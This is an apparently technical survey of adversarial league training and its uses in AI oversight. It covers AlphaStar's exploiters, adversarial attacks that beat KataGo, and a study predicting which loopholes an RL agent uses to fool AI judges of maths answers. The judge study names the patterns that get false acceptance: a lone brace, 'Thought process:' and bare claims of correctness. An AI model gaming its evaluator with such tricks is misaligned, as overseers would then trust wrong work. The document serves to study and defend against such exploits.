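| Agent's shortcuts so far | Evaluator's rules so far | Agent's score at equilibrium | Best response to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 1 | Evaluator looks for A |
| A | A, C | 0 | Agent uses B |
| A, B | A, C | 1 | Evaluator looks for B |
| A, B | A, B, C | 1/2 | Agent uses C |
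| A, B, C | A, B, C | 2/3 | None |

The oracle searches the whole game, so in the fourth row it finds shortcut C even though no agent in the table uses it. This lets the method find strategies that calculations using only known players would miss.

Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) in 2017, extending the method to games with too many strategies to list. PSRO uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response instead of an exact one, and it lets the developer choose any rule for turning the payoff table into a mixture of opponents. Putting all the weight on the latest player gives self-play, while weighting every player equally gives a form of fictitious play.

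The approximation weakens the stopping test. In the double oracle method, a failed search proves that no better response exists, but in PSRO it may only mean that training was too short or started in the wrong place. If PSRO finds no blind spot in an evaluator, the evaluator may still have one that the latest training run missed.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. Each round involves training a new player and testing it against all the others. A league of 900 players has about 400,000 pairs, and each pair needs enough matches for a reliable win rate. Zhang and colleagues describe variants that train several players in parallel to save time. They also note that Nash equilibria are generally intractable to compute in games that have more than two players and are not zero-sum, so some variants use other solution concepts. This is relevant to oversight, which is not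 zero-sum because good work benefits both sides.

### Rewarding diversity

Training against the Nash mixture can stop too early. In the disc game, the player at the centre ties with everyone, and so does a balanced mixture of any three players arranged around it like rock, paper and scissors. Once the population contains such a trio, no new player can beat the mixture, so the search ends, even if the three sit close to the centre and beat each other only narrowly. The search then misses players nearer the rim, which would exploit a predictable opponent much better.

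Balduzzi and colleagues proposed the *rectified Nash response* to keep the population growing. It trains a new version of each player that has positive probability in the Nash mixture, using as opponents only the members of the mixture that the player already beats or ties. Rock therefore trains against scissors and becomes better at beating it.

This training maximises a measure that they call *effective diversity*:

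d = Σ p_i p_j max(φ(i, j), 0),

where p_i is player i's probability in the mixture and φ is again the win rate minus one half. Only wins count. A rock-paper-scissors trio whose members beat each other 64% of the time scores 0.05. If they win every time, the score is 0.17. A population with one dominant player scores 0, because the mixture contains only that player. A player that loses in a new way adds nothing.

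The rule looks like the opposite of AlphaStar's, which trains learners against the opponents that beat them. Balduzzi and colleagues found that training this way shrinks the population's range in the disc game. Rock that trains against paper becomes more like scissors, paper that trains against scissors becomes more like rock, and the three players move closer together.

The two rules serve different aims. AlphaStar needed individual players that could withstand any opponent, so each had to repair its own weaknesses. The rectified method returns a whole population and relies on other members to cover each one's weaknesses. AlphaStar's rule is therefore more useful to a developer who will deploy a single evaluator, while a rule closer to the rectified method's suits one who needs a varied set of test agents. The rectified method can also make a population too diverse, filling it with narrow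 specialists if every player has a weakness that no other player shares.

In their Blotto and Lotto experiments, Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with responses to the uniform mixture, the Nash mixture and the rectified Nash mixture. The rectified method beat all the others in both games across a wide range of training budgets. The uniform and Nash methods performed about equally well. In Lotto, only the rectified method widened the population's range of strategies at every step.

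These are small games built around cycles, so they favour methods that seek diversity. The budgets counted only the training of new players, not computing the payoff table, which the uniform method doesn't need. The near tie between the uniform and Nash mixtures suggests that finding an equilibrium may not be worth the extra computation when opponents can be drawn uniformly from the archive.

### How many past players are enough

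The spinning-top picture, with many cycles among middling players and few among the strongest, affects how large the archive needs to be. Czarnecki and colleagues first work this out for an idealised game whose strategies form layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer.

Suppose a population has a fixed size, and each new player has to beat every current member before it replaces one of them. The new player can't come from a layer below that of the best members, because it would lose to them. If it comes from the same layer, it fills another place there. Once the population contains the whole layer, a player that beats everyone must come from a higher one. Training therefore keeps improving the population if the population is at least as large as the layer its best members have reached. If those members are still below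 the widest layer, the population has to be as large as that layer.

This size is sufficient but not always necessary. A layer of rock, paper and scissors has three strategies, but none of them beats both rock and paper, so a memory of two is enough to force progress. With a memory of one, training cycles through the three strategies.

Real games don't have such clean layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues use *Nash clusters* instead. The strategies with positive probability in the game's Nash mixture form the top cluster. Removing them and solving the remaining game gives the next cluster, and repeating this gives the rest. A new player that beats every member of a complete cluster must belong to a higher cluster, even if the population contains none of the weaker strategies.

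Czarnecki and colleagues tested the effect of population size by sampling about 1,000 players per game, using search programs of different depths and including some that tried to lose. Training started from the weakest players. At each step, the weakest available player that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations got stuck in cycles in all the real games, and larger ones improved more before getting stuck. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the best strategies in almost every case.

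Of the two artificial games, the disc game cycled at every population size, while a population of one was enough to prevent cycling in the game where ratings decided every result. The experiment trained no neural networks. It moved between ready-made players, always picking the weakest qualifying newcomer, so a real learner may make larger jumps and need fewer opponents.

Nobody can calculate the critical size in advance for a large game. Even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 strategies that behave differently. However, a player that begins by imitating skilled humans, as AlphaStar did, starts higher up the spinning top, where fewer styles of play remain to cover. An agent built on a capable language model might have the same advantage over one that starts from random weights.

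In oversight, though, the variety of good strategies may not shrink as players improve. It doesn't in Colonel Blotto, because the three areas are interchangeable and a good player has to vary where it puts its coins. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the game's Nash clusters kept growing with skill. Similarly, if an agent can hide the same error in any of a hundred functions in a program, and the evaluator can inspect only some of them, greater skill doesn't reduce the number of hiding places. The league would then need more variety as its players improved.

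### Average or strongest past opponent

A small experiment with noughts and crosses compared two ways of using the archive. Its purpose was to find a stable way to train models for debate, where one model proposes an answer and another attacks it in front of a judge. Two neural networks, one playing X and the other O, learned by reinforcement learning under three schedules:

- With no replay, each network trained only against the other's current version.
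- With mean replay, the system drew four opponents uniformly from the saved versions, including the current one, and the learner maximised its average score against them.
- With min replay, the system also drew four opponents, but it first played all four against the learner and then trained the learner against whichever did best.

Training without replay was unstable and gave the worst results. Mean replay was mostly smooth, with occasional sudden jumps and drops. Min replay performed best and was the most stable.

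Min replay favours hard opponents in much the same way as AlphaStar's default weighting, but it needs no payoff table. A single uniform draw picks one of the hardest tenth of opponents 10% of the time, while the hardest of four draws comes from that tenth 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). Finding the hardest of the four requires extra matches.

The ranking agrees with AlphaStar's results, but it is weak evidence about language models. Noughts and crosses has no hidden information, and perfect play always ends in a draw, so a single network can in principle learn a strategy that never loses. The main obstacle to learning it is forgetting. The experiment could not show how min replay behaves when the game itself is cyclic, or when a judge makes mistakes about who won.

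An archive of language models also takes more storage and memory. AlphaStar needed 55 million weights to play, or about 220 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so 900 players fit into roughly 200 gigabytes. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 900 copies would take more than 14 terabytes. That much disk space is affordable, but min replay with four opponents would also need 64 gigabytes of accelerator memory to keep them all loaded, before counting the learner. Both requirements grow in proportion to model size. If all the players share one base model and training changes only a small set of added weights, the league can store just those weights for each snapshot.

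## Exploiters: players trained only to find weaknesses

An archive contains only strategies that players have already used, so it may lack one that would expose a weakness. A league can search for new weaknesses by adding *exploiters*, players rewarded only for beating particular opponents. In AlphaStar's league, nine of the twelve learning players were exploiters.

### Why a strong all-round player is a poor tester

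Suppose an agent trains against ten evaluators, and each accepts its ordinary work 60% of the time. The agent then tries a trick that one evaluator always accepts and the other nine always reject. If the reward is the average over all ten, the trick earns 0.1 and ordinary work earns 0.6, so training makes the trick rarer. If the reward comes only from the evaluator with the blind spot, the trick earns 1, and training makes it more common.

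An exploiter can be a weak player overall. In StarCraft, an early all-out attack can beat an opponent that has neglected its defences but often loses to one that has prepared. A player that has to beat a whole league learns to avoid such gambles, so its matches don't show which opponents are unprepared.

Strong players also tend to explore little. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a player that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft, it handles them badly at first and loses more often, so training discourages building them long before the player could learn to use them well.

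In AlphaStar's payoff table, the main players consistently beat older main players and exploiters, while the exploiters beat one another in rock-paper-scissors cycles. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter and only about 200 among main players alone, where each player in a cycle had to beat the next at least 70% of the time. Exploiters made up roughly two thirds of the league, so trios with an exploiter were about 30 times as common as trios without one, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

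### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft has three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, each with its own units. For each race, the league trained one main player (a "main agent" in the paper), one *main exploiter* and two *league exploiters*. All learned from wins and losses with the same algorithm. The roles differed in which opponents they faced, when the system added a frozen copy of the player to the league, and whether the player then restarted from an earlier point.

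| | Main player | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% latest main players; 50% all past players, prioritised; 15% past main exploiters and main players it can no longer beat | Current main players; past main players half of the time and when its chance of winning is below 20% | All past players, prioritised |
| When a copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main players in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
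| Reset afterwards | Never | Always | 25% of the time |

At AlphaStar's training speed of about 50,000 steps per second, 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. A main exploiter therefore had at most 22 hours to find a weakness before it started again.

A main exploiter looks for any strategy that beats the current main players, even if other players could stop it easily, while a league exploiter looks for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Main exploiters don't target league exploiters, whose strategies may also have weaknesses.

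Suppose a main exploiter discovers an early attack that wins 75% of its games against all three main players. The system adds a frozen copy of the exploiter to the league, and the payoff table records the main players' low win rate against it. Prioritised sampling often selects this copy as their opponent, and the main players learn to defend against the attack. As their win rate rises, they meet the copy less often. Meanwhile, the original exploiter has started searching for another weakness.

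A reset returns an exploiter to a model trained to imitate human play on 971,000 recorded games. This model could build every unit in the game and, when tested online, ranked above 84% of human players, so a reset exploiter starts with basic competence and a wide choice of strategies. An exploiter that continued from its last success might keep finding variations of the same attack. During training, the exploiters quickly tried different combinations of units, while the main players changed more slowly. Main players never reset because they need to keep the defences they have learned.

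In some games, the main players received extra reward for following an opening from a human recording, such as a particular order of buildings, which also added variety to their play. The exploiters had no assigned opening and chose their own strategies.

### What the ablations isolate

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much exploiters help by adding one type at a time to a small league with one race and one map. The table gives the main players' Elo rating against a fixed set of test players. It also gives the whole league's relative population performance, which compares populations through their best mixtures of players.

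| League | Elo rating of main players | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main players only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

The first league used the best opponent-selection rule from the previous section, a rule that had gained only 21 Elo points over self-play. Adding both types of exploiter gained another 284 points, so on this measure adding new opponents helped far more than choosing better among old ones.

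The rating column measures the effect on the main players alone, which are the ones a developer would deploy. The population performance column also counts the exploiters, so a league can improve on it by gaining varied members even if its main player is as easy to exploit as before.

The test players may have favoured the larger leagues. Of the 57 test players, 20 were early league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, so main players that had trained with league exploiters had already met such opponents. Each added exploiter was another learner, so the larger leagues used more computation if the limit on training steps applied to each player. Vinyals and colleagues did not test league exploiters without main exploiters, so the last 131 points measure only the gain from adding league exploiters when main exploiters are already present.

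The earlier comparison of opponent-selection rules, which showed how past opponents reduce forgetting, used only main players, so it isolates the effect of choosing opponents from an archive without exploiters. A more detailed analysis also found that prioritised sampling produced stronger populations and less exploitable solutions than uniform sampling. But neither ablation combined exploiters with uniform sampling, so the claim that prioritising helps a main player learn from rare exploits rests on reasoning rather than a direct test.

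Both ablations were also short, running for at most 10 billion steps, about 5% of the full run. That is enough for only two or three main exploiters to reach their time limit one after another, so the ablations can't show whether exploiters remain useful after the main players have trained for weeks.

### When exploiters stop winning

In the full run, the main exploiters' performance fell over time. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main players were becoming more robust. An independent test supported this interpretation, as the main players beat a growing share of 17 strategies kept out of training. But an exploiter can also fail because it isn't strong enough to find an existing weakness. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) read the same payoff table this way. They noted that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main players late in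 training and suggested spending the computation elsewhere.

Games against people gave some support to the second reading. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level on StarCraft's online ladder, above 99.8% of ranked human players. But *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that in some of the recorded games, Grandmasters beat it easily with unusual strategies. One was the cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive towers next to the opponent's base early in the game. Vinyals and colleagues had included a cannon rush among the strategies they used to check robustness, so success against a trained version of a strategy did not guarantee success against a skilled human using it.

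The ladder games were also poorly suited to finding weaknesses. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study it over repeated games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play.

### A smaller copy with too little variety

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far less computing power. Their system generated training data about 73 times more slowly than AlphaStar's and processed it about 30 times more slowly. They trained agents to play only the Zerg race, on one map, in a league with one main player, two main exploiters and two league exploiters.

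The main player improved steadily, but in several repetitions it settled on one of two early attacks within a few days. The exploiters also used few types of unit, so the main player faced little that was new.

Han and colleagues traced much of the problem to the resets. Training an exploiter for as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With shorter attempts, an exploiter that restarted from human imitation could hardly catch up with a main player that never restarted, and the gap grew as training continued. Their imitation model was also weaker than AlphaStar's, so each exploiter had more to learn. Using only one race also left fewer new strategies to find.

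They responded by changing where exploiters started:

- *Specific exploiters* began from one of six imitation models, each fine-tuned on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy.
- *Evolutionary exploiters* restarted from the past evolutionary exploiter with the best record against the main player.
- *Adaptive evolutionary exploiters* restarted from a past exploiter that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the main player, preferably close to 50%. If none qualified, they returned to their original imitation model.

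Starting a new exploiter from the best past one avoids relearning, but it can fill the league with strong players that use similar strategies. In trials, this caused abrupt changes in the main player's training. The adaptive rule spreads the search over several lines of exploiters and avoids restarting from one that already wins easily. The final system combined this rule with general and specialised starting points.

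Han and colleagues compared the new league with their copy of AlphaStar's over seven days. Both used 32 GPUs to train the main player and 64 for the exploiters, but the new league divided those 64 among eight exploiters instead of four. Its exploiters used many more types of unit, and its main players were clearly stronger, but the league as a whole was only slightly stronger than the copy. This is consistent with exploiters being useful for their variety even when they aren't especially strong. The new league changed the number of exploiters, their starting points and their restart rule together, so the test doesn't show which change mattered most.

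Two further changes, unrelated to the search for exploits, improved results. Teaching the main player a few hand-written rules, such as which building to construct after seeing enemy aircraft, helped slightly, while penalising players for diverging too far from their own previous snapshot helped considerably.

With all these changes, the system trained for 57 days and won 35 of 36 games against human players ranked Master or Grandmaster. Both Masters were playing a race they did not specialise in. The system also had no camera restriction, whereas the final version of AlphaStar received less detail about enemy units outside its camera view and could not take some actions there.

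### Giving each exploiter a strategy to try

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, rebuilt AlphaStar's league for the Protoss race and found that its exploiters became less effective later in training. They suspected that free exploration from the imitation model no longer led to strategies that could challenge a strong main player. To fix this, they assigned each exploiter a strategy and kept it fixed until the next reset.

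They grouped recorded human games by the order in which players constructed buildings and units, and selected 193 varied strategies. During training, the system tracked how often the main player won with each strategy and how closely it managed to follow it. These two measures guided two types of exploiter:

- *Exploitative exploiters* took one of the strategies with which the main player won most often. They started from the current main player, so they could concentrate on executing the strategy better in detail.
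- *Explorative exploiters* took one of the strategies that the main player followed least accurately. They started from the imitation model and looked for weaknesses to unfamiliar plans.

At each reset, an exploiter became explorative 50% of the time and exploitative 30% of the time. The remaining 20% of the time, it trained without an assigned strategy, as in AlphaStar.

Training exploiters to follow unfamiliar strategies led to reward hacking. AlphaStar's method rewarded similarity between the planned and actual order of construction. On difficult plans, exploiters earned this reward by building the common units and leaving out the critical ones. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded each correct item only up to the first mistake, and added a training signal towards the item that should have come next. On six difficult plans, exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward never completed any,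 while those trained with the new method got the final step right 50% to 80% of the time when they had completed the earlier steps.

A five-day experiment separated the effect of the exploiters from that of another innovation, a model that predicts the opponent's hidden strategy. The table shows each main player's lowest win rate against any other main player in the experiment.

| Training method | Lowest win rate |
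|---|---|
| AlphaStar's league, rebuilt | 6% |
| With randomly assigned strategies for exploiters | 12% |
| With exploitative and explorative exploiters | 21% |
| With opponent prediction only | 19% |
| With the new exploiters and opponent prediction | 50% |

Assigning strategies at random helped, and choosing them based on the main player's record helped more. The large improvement came only when the main player could also recognise what its opponent was doing. An exploiter may reveal a weakness that the main player lacks the information to fix, and opponent prediction may have supplied that information. However, the measure covers only main players from this experiment, so it provides little evidence about weaknesses that none of them could exploit.

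After ten days, the complete method's main player won at least 44% of its games against every model from either league. The rebuilt AlphaStar's main player won 1% of its games against the opponent it did worst against. The complete method also includes opponent prediction, so the exploiters don't account for the whole difference.

The final version of the AI player trained against exploiters for 50 days, then played 20 games against each of three professional players. The professionals could watch recordings between games and try new strategies, and two of them had chosen to be paid more for each win. The AI player led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned its habits, and it won 32 of the 60 games. The professionals had found weaknesses that remained after the training, but no strategy that won every time.

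The assigned strategies also limit the search because they come from human games, so they direct exploiters towards plans that people already use. Only exploiters without an assigned strategy can search freely for other plans.

### Learning from the target's own estimates

Most exploiters learn only from the final result, so they may need many games to discover which moves helped. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) adds feedback at every move, based on the target's own estimates. Many game-playing systems estimate how well they will do after each possible action. In a zero-sum game, a position that is bad for the target is good for the exploiter, so a low estimate from the target can serve as a reward.

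At each step before the end of the match, the exploiter receives

r = R − αγ max Q(s′, a),

where R is the game's own reward and s′ is the next position. Q(s′, a) is the target's estimate of its future reward if it takes action a there, and the maximum runs over all its possible actions. The discount γ is 0.995, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the estimate gets. Suppose a win is worth 10, a loss −10, and α is 0.01. If the exploiter's move leaves the target with a best estimate of −8, the exploiter gains about 0.08. If the target's best estimate is +8, the exploiter loses about 0.08.

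This could reward an exploiter for prolonging a match it is winning. To prevent that, Bairamian and colleagues shift the extra reward down so that it is never above zero. They acknowledge that the best strategy under the altered reward may differ from the best strategy in the original game.

A more serious limitation is that the target's estimates may be wrong, especially in a blind spot. If the target overrates a position from which it can be beaten, the extra reward pushes the exploiter away from that position. α has to be small so that the final result outweighs this extra reward. In Connect 4, where the opponent's estimates came from looking only three moves ahead, a player that learned from those estimates alone did badly, with a score that settled around −0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. A player that gave the estimates a weight of 0.01 learned much faster than one that ignored them.

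The largest test used one-on-one sword fights in *For Honor*, a commercial game by Ubisoft, where several members of the team worked. The league had one main player and one main exploiter. The exploiter succeeded when it beat the current main player in 85% of fights, and then restarted from random weights. In each of three 24-hour runs, the new method produced 11 successful exploiters. Hand-written rewards for landing or avoiding hits produced 9 in their best runs, and learning only from wins and losses did worse. Over about 100 hours, the new method produced 16, compared with 13 for wins and losses alone.

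The main player trained with the new exploiters beat the other three methods' main players in 66% to 80% of fights, though Bairamian and colleagues compared only the best run of each method. A simpler reward can work better in some games. For example, being hit carries little penalty in the Atari game *Boxing*, and rewarding each punch that landed was more effective there than using the target's estimates.

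### What exploiters cost

The three StarCraft leagues used most of their training hardware to train exploiters. In the table, the totals for AlphaStar and for Huang and colleagues are the resources per learning player multiplied by the number of players.

| League | Learning players (exploiters) | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 12 (9) | 384 TPUs, 50,400 CPU cores | 44 days |
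| TStarBot-X | 9 (8) | 144 GPUs, 13,440 CPU cores | 57 days |
| Huang and colleagues | 4 (3) | 256 GPUs, 18,400 CPU cores | 50 days |
| Bairamian and colleagues, *For Honor* | 2 (1) | 2 GPUs, one machine running the game | 1 to 4 days |

TPUs are Google's own processors for machine learning. The figures don't measure efficiency directly, because AlphaStar learned all three races on four maps while the two Tencent systems each learned one race on one map. Huang and colleagues claim to have used orders of magnitude fewer resources than AlphaStar. Per learning player, they ran about one seventh as many games at once as AlphaStar, processed steps at a little over a fifth of the speed, and used slightly more CPU cores. Much of the reduction came from training four players instead of twelve.

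Exploiters use a lot of compute because much of their training isn't reused. A main player builds on its earlier training, but AlphaStar's training process discarded a main exploiter's progress after each attempt. An attempt that reached the time limit used 32 TPUs for about 22 hours, or roughly 700 TPU-hours, and could still find no weakness. The search also has to continue for as long as the main player changes, because fixing one weakness can create another.

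## Why opponents find blind spots, and which ones they miss

The case for adding opponents such as AlphaStar's exploiters rests on an argument with four steps:

1. A model's own training covers only the situations that its own play produces, so errors in other situations go uncorrected.
2. An opponent rewarded for the model's errors moves towards the situations that the model handles badly.
3. Each error that the opponent finds becomes training data for the model.
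4. Repeating the process lowers the model's exploitability.

The argument works only if the opponent can find the weakness within the number of games or outputs it can try. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour the learner has tried. If each attempt hits a weakness with probability p, then N attempts hit it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. At one hit per 100,000 attempts, an opponent with 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of hitting the weakness at least once, and one hit is rarely enough to change what it does. Partial successes can lead it closer, but some weaknesses don't allow any.

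Go is a favourable test case. The strongest programs play far better than people, and the rules settle who won, so nobody can mistake a loss for good play.

### A position that self-play almost never produced

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play. It combines a neural network with a tree search, and researchers measure the size of the search in visits per move. At 64 visits it already plays better than any human, yet it misjudged large groups of stones that form a closed loop.

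A player captures a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. David Wu, who created KataGo, explained the likely error in comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network can count liberties by adding up partial counts along the stones. This works for a group that branches like a tree. Around a loop, the network can count the same liberties two or three times, which makes the group look safer than it is. Wu found that breaking the loop removed the error even when the rest of the position barely changed.

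Wu estimated that large, vulnerable loops arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. The simple count is therefore right more than 99.9% of the time, and training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method. He was just over 70% confident in this general account. One piece of evidence is that after KataGo's training run began to start a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from positions with such loops, the network's predictions changed sharply within two months.

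In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network's design caused the blind spot. They used self-play to train a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant points on the board. The program reached top-human level, but an attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits by capturing a loop of stones. The researchers now suspect self-play is the cause, because playing an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way does little to encourage exploration.

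A later paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), compared a standard network with one that mixes the two designs. Against the original loop attacker, the standard network lost 70.44% of its games and the mixed network lost 23.91%. Both had learned from a million human games rather than from self-play, yet the standard one was still easy to beat. Human games rarely contain large loops either, so the missing positions may matter more than who played the games. The test was narrow, because every game began from one of 24 openings that already contained a loop, and Ju and colleagues trained no new attacker against the mixed network.

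### Training an attacker

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Each attacker learned only from its own moves. During its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's weights.

An attacker with random starting weights would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained the attacker against early, weak versions. As its win rate rose, they moved to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search. This schedule made it possible for the attacker to find the weakness.

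Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. When they repeated the training against this version, a new attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a loop and then captured it. The new attacker beat the unpatched KataGo in 97.3% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it plays far above human strength. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

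Neither attacker plays Go well. KataGo beats professionals, the attackers beat KataGo, and amateurs beat the attackers. This creates a cycle near the top of the game, where the spinning-top picture predicts few cycles. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost the loop of stones.

People could exploit the weakness too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. This strongly supports the claim that an opponent rewarded for causing errors finds weaknesses that ordinary play misses.

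A failed attack is harder to interpret. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, a standard attack found no weakness in players trained on Simple Push, a small game in which one player tries to work out which of two landmarks the other is guarding. The researchers then let players send messages that had no effect on movement or scoring, and the attack succeeded against new players trained on this version. The attack on the original players may have failed because they were sound or because the attacker did not search well enough.

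### Patching one attack at a time

KataGo's developers responded to the loop attack by starting some self-play games from loop positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the patched program, and the attacker won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops.

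The same thing happened with later versions. Tseng and colleagues trained a loop attacker that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board* by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the work. KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training data, but another loop attacker then beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

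They also found a weakness unrelated to loops. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under this rule and its network receives a signal marking the forbidden moves.

Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker for nine rounds, to see whether attacks would eventually stop working. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the updated KataGo. The table compares the results with the earlier attacks.

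| Program attacked | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Early pass | 99.9% without search | 0.13% |
| Original KataGo | Loop | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 14% |
| KataGo trained on loop positions | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop, by the last attacker in the series | 42% at 65,536 visits | 26% |
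| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop, by a newly trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | Under 5% |

These failures happened because each fix was too narrow. The attackers all used loops, but they varied the size and position of the loop and the shape of the stones inside it. KataGo learned to handle the variations it had seen, and the next attacker found a new one. A human who understands one of these attacks can counter the others about as easily. Forgetting does not explain the failures. With at least 16 visits, each version of KataGo usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, because its training data still included games from every round.

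An archive of past opponents would therefore not have solved this problem. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they suggest looking for faster ways to produce many different attacks.

### Whether repetition makes a model harder to exploit

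The nine rounds made KataGo harder to exploit only when it searched deeply. At 256 visits, a new attacker won more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the first loop attacker learned to beat the original program. At 4,096 visits, the new attacker stalled at 4%, whereas the first loop attacker had reached 97% against the original. More training might have raised the new attacker's win rate, since the last attacker in the series did much better at high search.

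Each round had only one attacker, which started from the previous round's attacker, so this was not a league. Tseng and colleagues think that three of the nine attackers got stuck on poor strategies. Several exploiters with different starting points might have covered more kinds of loop. Both Go teams call population methods a promising next step, but neither tried one.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* tested training against a population of opponents in two small games. In a laser-tag game, a player trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to a new attacker that had trained for fewer than 15 million steps on average. The researchers then trained players against populations of 20 to 80 opponents. New attackers needed more steps to beat these players, and larger populations generally gave more protection. In the other game, Simple Push, populations of more than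 two brought no significant gain. The opponents differed only in their random starting weights, so the experiment gives little evidence about exploiters with different aims. Training against a population of n opponents also multiplies the training compute by n + 1.

In oversight, step 3 also depends on trusted answers, since nothing like Go's final score shows when an evaluator has accepted wrong work.

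### Which loopholes an agent finds first

An exploiter's search budget determines which weaknesses it finds, so it would help to predict which ones it can find with a given budget. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to do this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* for AI judges that check maths answers. These judges sometimes accept an answer that consists only of an opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a claim to be correct.

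Their prediction multiplies two numbers. One is how often the agent produces a given pattern before training, and the other is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With N outputs per training step, the *exposure* of a pattern is

exposure = N × (rate of production) × (rate of false acceptance).

Suppose an agent writes 256 outputs per step. If 2% of them are bare claims of correctness and the judge accepts 60% of these, about three earn a reward per step. If only 0.4% are a lone brace and the judge accepts 90% of these, about one earns a reward per step. The agent should exploit the bare claim first, although the judge is worse at catching the brace.

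Lyu and colleagues tested 14 such patterns on seven judges. The agent, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, produced one by itself in only 19 of 174,760 sampled outputs. Even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded about eight in a run of 300 steps, while each pattern that agents did exploit had been rewarded at least 234 times beforehand. The researchers therefore planted the patterns at different rates in a short round of fine-tuning, then recorded the exposures and trained the agent with the judge's verdict as its only reward.

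The agent exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. The judge's false acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and the agent's rate of production alone identified it in 2.

Ten further runs tested predictions that the researchers had committed to before training:

- In four runs, they repeated an earlier run but made the judge reject one pattern by rule, as a developer might when patching a known trick. Exposure named the next winner in three of the four. The false acceptance rate alone named none.
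- In six runs, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure pointed to one and a single factor pointed to the other. Exposure was right in all six.

That makes nine correct predictions out of ten. In all nine, exploitation also began within the range of steps that the researchers had predicted.

The judge's general accuracy was again a poor predictor of whether the agent would fool it. The agent fooled one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems. That judge's developers had built it from a model with 93.3% accuracy, which the agent fooled in one run. The more accurate judge accepted a single brace as an answer on 63% of problems, and the other did so on only 13%.

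Exploitation appeared only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a share q of answers earns the reward, each rewarded answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

The weight is 1.9 at q = 20%, which is typical of hard problems in these runs, and 0.7 at q = 64%, which is typical of easy ones. A trick therefore has more influence on training when few honest answers succeed. The hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

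As in Go, patching a single blind spot did not end exploitation. Blocking a pattern that had won an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the agent settled on another pattern. The forecast also predicts only which loophole the agent exploits first. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the other pattern later took over because the judge accepted it more often.

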